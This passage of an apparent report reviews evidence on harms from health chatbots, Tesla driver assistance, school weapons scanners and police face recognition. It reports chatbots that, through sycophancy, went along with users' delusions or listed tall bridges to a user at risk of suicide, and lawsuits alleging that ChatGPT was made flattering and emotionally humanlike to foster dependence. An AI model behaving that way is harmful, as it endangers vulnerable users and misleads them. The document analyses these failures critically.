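The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a later study by the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, which tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 29 standard cases. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they performed poorly at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations that a doctor draws up first and then narrows down. A patient who has just noticed a symptom is still at this early stage.

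*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three general models on patients' questions about breathing problems and ranked GPT-5.5 first for acceptable answers, triage and consistency. All three models sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care, and they made major safety errors, especially in acute cases. These two studies show that newer models still have gaps, but neither had members of the public ask the questions, so they cannot show whether the losses in the Oxford-led trial have shrunk.

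A chatbot built to ask questions produced a much more favourable result. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were describing their own symptoms, to five versions of an experimental system based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. Two versions worked through the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own follow-up questions.

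The researchers compared the system's five most likely diagnoses with the one that participants said a clinician had given them. That diagnosis was among the five in 78% of cases for the versions with standard questions and 72% for the versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. All four versions did significantly better than the one led by the user. For 517 participants, other doctors read the conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. Clinicians who did not know who had written each list judged the chatbot's lists more accurate.

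This suggests that much of the first loss in the Oxford-led trial is avoidable, since asking questions helped even with a model that is now old. The comparison with doctors put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they could only read the conversation and could not examine the patient or ask about anything the chatbot had missed. The researchers worked for Google, and they relied on participants to report what their clinicians had diagnosed.

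The study checked what was on the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, but not what participants believed or did after reading it. A person with a list of five possible diagnoses may still not know whether to call an ambulance. Every participant used AI, so the study also cannot show whether they made better decisions than they would have with a search engine.

### Chatbots as therapists

The main concern with therapy is how the system responds when a user is in danger or has lost touch with reality. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues reviewed therapist guides used by major medical institutions to establish what good therapy requires, then tested whether language models, including GPT-4o, met those requirements.

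In one test, the models received descriptions of people with mental illnesses and answered questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with each person. The answers showed stigma, more of it towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. A therapist who showed such stigma could put clients off treatment.

In another test, the researchers sent messages that a client with suicidal thoughts, delusions or other serious symptoms might write. In one, the user had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some systems listed bridges without addressing the risk of suicide. Some also went along with delusions, which Moore and colleagues think is probably due to sycophancy. Newer and larger models had the same problems, as did some chatbots sold for therapy.

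The audit tested responses to difficult messages that the researchers chose, so it does not show how often real users receive dangerous answers or what happens to them afterwards. Newer models may also handle the bridge question better, particularly now that it is well known, so a fair test of them would need new messages.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the effect on users of Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College had built for therapy. The trial recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had access to Therabot and the other 104 stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the group with the chatbot.

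The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so the improvement it found is encouraging for people who would otherwise get no treatment. It does not show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist. Some of the improvement could also have come from expecting to get better or from having something to talk to, which a waiting list does not control for. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that someone confiding in a general chatbot does not have.

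The audit and the trial are compatible because Moore and colleagues looked for the worst responses, while Heinz and colleagues measured average symptoms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case, but a million users would include about 1,000. Neither study compared a purpose-built system with a general one on the same clients, so the main argument for purpose-built systems is that they have been tested for the job and are supervised while doing it.

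### Why ECRI put chatbots at the top of its list

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates patient safety, publishes an annual list of the ten most significant health technology hazards. In 2026 it ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first, above sudden losses of access to hospital computer systems. ECRI applies "misuse" to patients and staff who rely on chatbots with good intentions, so most of what it describes is misapplication.

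ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives several reasons for this ranking. Nobody regulates general chatbots as medical devices or has validated them for healthcare, yet more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI's analysis. The answers sound expert even when unreliable. ECRI's experts report that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses and unnecessary tests, and have invented body parts. Bias in the training data could also worsen existing inequalities in care.

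In one of its examples, ECRI tested a chatbot with a question about surgery with electrical instruments, in which a pad on the patient's skin carries the current safely out of the body. ECRI asked whether staff could place the pad over the shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said they could, which would have put a patient at risk of burns.

ECRI chooses its topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests. The ranking is therefore an expert judgement about where hospitals should direct their attention. It does not show that chatbots injured more patients in 2026 than counterfeit medical products, which ranked third.

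### What the state attorneys general allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states coordinated the suits, share lawyers and use long identical passages. The eight complaints should therefore not count as eight independent investigations, and the states still have to prove their allegations.

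The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when it had no good grounds for saying so and the products were harmful. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". They say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and delusions, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. According to the complaints, OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to keep people using the product and make them dependent on it. Other claims concern children's data and the behaviour of AI agents.

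If the states are right about the sycophancy, the behaviour that makes a chatbot a poor therapist was also commercially useful, and a warning to users would not remove that incentive. Internal documents could show whether the states are right better than any outside test.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI also says it consults outside experts and reminds people to take breaks. A spokesperson said the company wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

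OpenAI adds that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures do not answer the complaint very well, because a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it, and the average can be low even if a small number of vulnerable people spend hours a day talking to it.

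Florida had brought a similar suit in June. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Individuals have also sued. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleged that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. He argues that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. In a separate case, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental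 health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

Such cases can show what a chatbot wrote, because the conversation is usually saved. It is much harder to know what the person would have done without the chatbot. Many people with early symptoms of a clot put off seeing a doctor anyway, and the Oxford-led trial found that people without a chatbot also underestimated how serious their scenarios were.

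### People with no doctor to ask

When a user cannot see a doctor, it is fairer to compare a chatbot with the user's other options, which for some people are a search engine, a relative's opinion or nothing. Chatbots are available at any hour, cost little or nothing and do not require waiting weeks for an appointment. ECRI accepts that they can provide valuable assistance, and expects more patients to rely on them because of higher costs and the closure of hospitals and clinics.

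Whether a chatbot helps therefore depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Suppose a chatbot gives the same advice in two towns, and in each town 60 of every 100 people with an urgent illness go to a doctor after consulting it. In the first town, only 40 would have gone without the chatbot because care is expensive, so 20 more people see a doctor. In the second, 80 would have gone, so 20 fewer do.

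The Oxford-led trial provides some evidence on this point, because its control group used ordinary sources. People using chatbots were no better or worse than the control group at choosing a level of care, but they were worse at naming the condition. All the participants could read the scenario in English and use the internet, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would struggle to find or understand medical websites. Older symptom checkers are also a low standard for comparison. Breda and colleagues cite studies in which the checkers' diagnoses were right only 20% to 40% of the time.

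Improving access to help is a better reason to use chatbots for some health tasks than for others. People often lack help with understanding a doctor's diagnosis or preparing questions for an appointment, and when a chatbot provides it, a professional can still correct its mistakes. A chatbot that tells someone they don't need an appointment removes that chance. Patients who cannot afford a doctor would benefit most from such advice, but would also be harmed most if it were wrong.

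### Is health still outside the design?

OpenAI now invites users to connect their medical records to ChatGPT and get help with test results, so answering health questions has become part of what ChatGPT is for. The feature is meant to attract people with such questions, including those who are sick and worried. When general chatbots were new, a maker could plausibly say that someone who asked about chest pain was using a writing tool for medicine, but that is harder to argue for a company that offers this feature.

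OpenAI still says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. A user who changes the dose of a prescribed drug on the chatbot's advice alone is fairly clearly using it for treatment, but ordinary conversations are much harder to classify. Someone who asks whether a blood result is normal is often deciding whether to call the doctor, and a reassuring explanation may persuade them not to, even if the chatbot never offers a diagnosis. Many of the users in KFF's poll also said they were deciding whether to seek care.

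It therefore seems fairer to treat a wrong answer to an ordinary health question as poor performance at a task the maker has taken on. Misapplication is still the better description when a user ignores a clear limit or the maker has not sold health features. The label affects who should act. If users are at fault, better instructions might help, but if the product performs its own task badly, the maker has to improve it and test it with the people who will use it. The experiment with Fitbit users suggests, for example, having the chatbot ask about symptoms before it answers.

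Therapy is further from the advertised purpose, because reading test results and comparing insurance plans do not involve treating a mental illness. But people can start using a chatbot for therapy without deciding to. A student who asks for help with an essay may mention that she can't sleep, and a few weeks later she may be telling the chatbot things she tells nobody else. No single message marks the change, so the chatbot's maker is better placed than she is to notice it.

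## Investigations of physical harm from cars and weapons scanners

Drivers can slip from one use of a system into another without deciding to, as people who confide in chatbots can. For instance, a driver may look at a phone after an hour of watching the road. Many cars record steering, braking and video, so they leave better evidence of this change than most systems do. Investigators can use these records to work out what a driver could have seen before a crash, and whether and when the driver reacted.

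### Driver assistance and cars that drive themselves

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving systems by how they divide the work between car and driver. A Level 2 system controls both speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which slows for the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but it too is Level 2. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), a document from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says that the driver of such a car remains fully responsible for driving it and for obeying traffic law.

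Tesla's robotaxis use an automated driving system, which does not depend on a supervising driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that these cars, which number about 1,000, drive too fast past schools. If the allegation is true, the system is failing at the task it was designed for, whereas a Tesla using Full Self-Driving has a driver who should stop it from speeding.

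A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. In the 2016 manual for its Model S, Tesla said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and told drivers not to use it on city streets, in construction zones or near cyclists and pedestrians. It recommended the cruise control mainly for dry, straight roads. But the car let drivers switch on both features on any type of road, as NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) points out. The operational design domain was therefore only advice, and each driver had to judge whether a road was suitable.

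### The first Autopilot inquiry

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver did not brake or steer. NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 43,781 cars and closed it in January 2017.

NHTSA found no defect in Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking, and no incident in which either failed to perform as designed. Tesla had designed the emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions. None of the dozen other carmakers NHTSA asked said that its system would brake for crossing traffic.

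The investigators also considered inattentive drivers, because a risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a safety defect in US law. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. Autopilot's main safeguard detected hands on the wheel by measuring small turning forces. If the car sensed no hands, it displayed a warning, sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a more insistent one 10 seconds after that, and began to slow down after another 5 seconds. From September 2016, drivers who ignored the warnings could not use Autopilot for the rest of the journey. The agency concluded that Tesla appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk.

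The agency identified no defect trend but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Most of the crashes it reviewed developed in less than three seconds, so it considered a seven-second lapse uncommon but foreseeable. It treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of the inquiry.

### The 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a second inquiry in 2021 after Teslas had crashed into first responders' vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and closed the inquiry in April 2024. For the 446 crashes from 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined video, data recorders and vehicle logs. For the 510 crashes over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows.

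| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver probably switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
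| Excluded: test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The investigators set aside 489 of the 956 crashes, including 16 of the 29 fatal ones. Headlines that attribute all 956 to Autopilot are therefore wrong. The 131 crashes with too little information could have been of any type, so the counts for the other types may be too low.

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. The true number of injuries is probably higher, because the agency's table lists injuries only for the 143 crashes the agency examined in detail.

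For 109 of those 143 crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes (at least ten in 19 of them), two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 156 metres in five seconds, so many of these drivers had a good chance to brake. But in 82% of 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the same was true of steering.

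One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a lorry turning across its path. The crash closely resembled the one in Williston seven years earlier, and both happened on roads with cross traffic, which limited-access highways are built to avoid. In North Carolina in March 2023, another Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The agency judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the Virginia crash, and could have avoided the North Carolina crash or made it less severe.

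The other two groups involved different mistakes. In the 145 crashes where a car lost its grip, drivers were using Autosteer in slippery conditions, against Tesla's advice. In the other 111, drivers seem to have turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but no longer steered, and the driver may not have realised this. Investigators studied 55 crashes of this kind in detail, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering.

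None of these counts gives a crash rate, which would require knowing how many crashes happened and how far people drove with Autopilot on. Tesla did not know about every crash because it receives data only if the car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. Even then, it receives data mostly when an airbag or similar device has gone off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Most other carmakers that the agency asked wait for customers to report a crash, so a maker with more reports may have better data rather than more crashes.

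The braking figures also lack a comparison group. Drivers who looked up in time mostly avoided crashing, so they are not in the data, and people who crash without driver assistance also often brake late. The 82% figure shows that inattention contributed to many of these crashes, but not that Autopilot made drivers less attentive. The agency relied on its study of the car's design for that conclusion.

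### Why NHTSA held the design responsible

NHTSA argued that Autopilot did much of the driving but did little to check that anyone was supervising it. Drivers could engage it easily, and it controlled the car well enough that they became confident in it. The agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, and concludes that this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Most of this misuse is misapplication, since the drivers meant no harm.

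The drivers had crashed even though they satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it means the safeguard was measuring the wrong thing. A hand on the wheel is only a proxy for attention, since a driver can rest one there while reading a message.

Comparisons with other makers' Level 2 systems supported the same conclusion. When a driver steered slightly in those cars, lane-keeping paused and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with permissive controls. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers used words such as "assist" or "team". The agency did not test how the name affects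 drivers, and the experiment with a humanlike AI is only indirect evidence of such an effect.

The agency reached a different conclusion from the one in 2017 partly because it had first examined mainly whether the car performed as Tesla had designed it to, and in the second inquiry examined whether that design suited the way people behave. The evidence had also changed. In 2017 the agency had seen only isolated cases of drivers who were confused about which features were on, but in the second inquiry it found 111 crashes involving such confusion. Long lapses of attention had also turned out to be much more common among crashes than the early cases suggested.

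Tesla's defence is that it repeatedly tells drivers to stay attentive. The company described the system's limits in the manual and software update notes, and made owners accept an agreement before they first used Autosteer. Each time they switched it on, a message reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. A driver who reads a phone despite these warnings is knowingly breaking the rules.

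That is a good reason to blame the driver, but it does not settle whether the maker should have done more. NHTSA had already noted in 2017 that drivers do not always read manuals or follow warnings, and that makers therefore have to design for inattentive drivers. A driver can also sincerely accept the message at the start of a journey and lose concentration later.

### The recall and the review of its effect

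In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot, conceding that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse in some circumstances. The company disagreed with US safety regulators' findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). Teslarati reports that the software update added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and suspended access for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer on unsuitable roads, so the operational design domain remained advisory despite the added warnings.

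NHTSA started reviewing the recall on the day it closed the investigation. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who find the warnings annoying are likely to leave that part off, and they may be the ones who need it most.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in the agency's own tests with the camera covered, investigators could not detect any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This result concerns one condition and one part of the remedy. The 20 crashes do not prove that the recall failed either, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

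By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those it recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This rate is very high for a recall, but it measures how many cars have the new software, not whether their drivers pay more attention.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla had also advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though its cars could not make such trips. The company had already renamed the second product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so avoided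 a 30-day suspension of its licences.

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and argues that this also steered customers towards paying for Full Self-Driving. Full Self-Driving is more capable, but drivers still have to supervise it.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he reached down for his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

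The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues against the verdict. McGee was steering with one hand and overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and the Chamber contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop for imaginary hazards and cause a rear-end collision.

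The objection to roadside braking is reasonable, but the case against blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads is weaker. Tesla had already told drivers which roads were unsuitable, and NHTSA found in 2017 that the car adjusted the timing of its warnings to the class of road, so the car had at least some of the information needed to block Autopilot. The same document says designers should consider restricting a Level 2 system outside its intended roads. Even if other makers had not done this in 2019, that does not show that Tesla was unable to.

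It is harder to say whether such a block would have saved Benavides Leon. McGee might have watched the road if he had been steering himself, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. The jury's 33% is a judgement about responsibility and doesn't measure how much Autopilot contributed.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, 2025), but the judge upheld it and Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 several organisations filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation,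 or roughly $129 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The inquiry covered about 2.9 million cars and started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since made changes to deal with it.

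These incidents differ from most Autopilot crashes because the driver may have been watching. In at least some of them, the car seems to have stopped at a red light and then set off again. A driver who sees the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this, and may have only a moment to react. NHTSA is therefore examining whether sudden manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to supervise the system. If they do not, the driver has used the system as instructed, and the problem is a malfunction or design flaw rather than misapplication.

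NHTSA formally requested information from Tesla in December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By September 2026 the number of reports had grown to about 80, but the inquiry was still at its first stage and the agency had not ordered a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

Another inquiry concerns crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software meant to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. An operational design domain that excludes poor visibility protects people only if the car or the driver detects the change in conditions in time.

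Tesla has worked on an improved version of the detection software and estimated that it might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company also told the agency that limitations in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may be more such crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). The agency is also looking into how Tesla reports crashes, according to Electrek.

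Reports of deaths have continued, but the evidence that driver assistance was on varies. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirmed it was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. When another Model 3 hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a resident, the early evidence was the driver's statement to sheriff's deputies (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings on three further crashes that are so heavily redacted that the public can learn little from them. None of these reports establishes that driver assistance caused the crash.

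### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies makes walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to distinguish weapons from everyday objects. Visitors can usually keep their bags with them, which appeals to schools that want to avoid queues. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC said that scanners in schools had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles.

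According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student then used the knife to stab another student. Staff responded by raising the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of everyone who walked through set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 of them each morning. That many searches would bring back the queues that the scanners were meant to prevent.

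A school that relied on the scanner to catch knives was using it as advertised, unlike the many Tesla drivers who ignored the maker's advice. If the allegations are true, this is a communication failure in Raji and colleagues' taxonomy. The school could still have reduced the risk by testing the scanner with the kinds of knives it was worried about.

Evolv settled the case without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about its scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing, not about whether the technology worked. The missed knife is strong evidence that the scanner could not detect all weapons, but one stabbing cannot show how often it missed them or whether an ordinary metal detector would have done better.

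### From the cause of one crash to the risk of a system

Investigators can often establish with great confidence what happened in a single case. They can show, for example, that a lorry was visible for seven seconds, that Autopilot was on and that nobody braked, and conclude that an attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. To show that Autopilot caused the crash, they would also need to know what the same driver would have done in a car without Autopilot, which they can't learn from a data recorder.

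With enough driving data, researchers could compare crash rates, but the published comparisons have serious flaws. In 2017 NHTSA calculated that the number of crashes per mile that set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer in its cars. The calculation included all miles after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, and only about a third of the cars had been driven before installation. It therefore could not show that Autosteer prevented crashes when it was on.

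Tesla's more recent figures have similar problems. Sina reports the company's claim of one major crash for every 5.3 million miles driven with Full Self-Driving, which Tesla presents as better than the human average. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a broader federal category of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that it had compared fairly new Teslas with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.

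Tesla counts a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on within five seconds of impact, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If the system steers towards danger and the driver takes control ten seconds before a collision, the crash appears in the federal data but not in Tesla's figure. Researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone, because carmakers do not have to report how many miles people drive with the system on.

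Even an accurate average could hide the harm from misapplication. Suppose drivers supervise a system properly for 90% of their miles and have one major crash per 10 million miles. For the other 10%, they look at their phones and have one major crash per million miles. The overall rate would be one major crash per 5.3 million miles, the same as the figure Tesla reports, but more than half of those crashes would happen while drivers were looking at their phones.

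## Court cases and inquiries in policing, immigration and sentencing

Officials who act on a face match or a risk score seldom record how much it influenced their decision. Courts and public inquiries have tried to work out how such decisions were made in cases about face recognition in policing, a voice check on immigrants' English tests, and a risk score that judges used in sentencing. The evidence on a fourth system, the opioid risk score NarxCare, comes mainly from patients, clinicians and a legal scholar.

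### Face recognition as a source of leads

Police submit a "probe" image, such as a still from a security camera, and face recognition software searches mugshots and driving licence photographs for similar faces, according to BridgeDetroit. Police are supposed to treat the result as a lead. A Kentucky League of Cities template policy for police (2025) states that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause", the level of evidence American police need for an arrest.

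If a face recognition program wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people, a police search of a database of 5 million will return about 50 false matches, whether or not the culprit is in the database. All 50 people will resemble the culprit, because the software picks faces by their similarity. An officer who compares the photographs and sees a strong likeness therefore has very little evidence that they show the same person.

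After the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon advised police to set its threshold to 95% or 99%, because a higher threshold shortens the list of matches. This removes many false matches but also some correct ones, especially when the pictures are poor. A match above the threshold is still not an identification, because the percentage does not account for how many people the police searched.

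A threshold also doesn't make up for a bad probe image. Las Vegas police ran 924 searches in 2019 and classified the images used in 451 of them as "non-suitable", according to Techdirt's *Las Vegas Police Are Running Lots Of Low Quality Images* (2020). Searches with suitable images produced at least one likely candidate 67% of the time, and poor images did much worse. The department presumably searched with poor images anyway because a search takes little effort and an occasional lead seems better than none. That is reasonable only if everyone who later handles the lead knows how weak it is.

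The Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* describes how, when a suspect's blurred image produced no good leads, some analysts in New York searched instead with a photograph of a celebrity they thought looked similar. Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology* recounts a search with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson. Detectives chose a man from the results, and police eventually arrested him for petty larceny. He may have been the thief, but the search showed only that he looked like Harrelson, who analysts thought looked like the thief.

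Analysts have also submitted forensic sketches, which fail in the vast majority of searches. Other analysts have used 3D modelling software to fill in missing parts of a face. According to Vice's *Police are feeding celebrity photos into facial recognition software to solve crimes*, a photograph showing 60% of a face could then receive a confidence rating of 95%. Such an image could pass a strict threshold even though software generated much of the face.

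### From a lead to an arrest

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler trace the error to an email list for police and private investigators. A bank investigator sent the list a picture of the suspect, and someone ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition software, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized".

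Yu and Wessler work for the ACLU, which represents Williams, so this is one side's account, but it shows how a lead can become an identification without anybody deciding that it should. The detectives also compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They seem to have assumed that this confirmed the match, although the software had selected Williams because she looked like the suspect.

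A line-up can fail in the same way. If the software picks out a lookalike and police place that person among people who resemble the suspect less, a witness will tend to choose the lookalike, so the identification is not independent evidence that the software was right. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition had produced a possible match from grainy surveillance pictures, and a restaurant employee had picked him from a line-up. Dillon's lawsuit alleges that police did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, or that a search of licence plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the charges.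 ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match.

Basic checks would have cleared many of them. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police wanted. Angela Lipps was babysitting in Tennessee in July 2025 when US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Florida case in which the justice system failed an innocent man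 at nearly every step.

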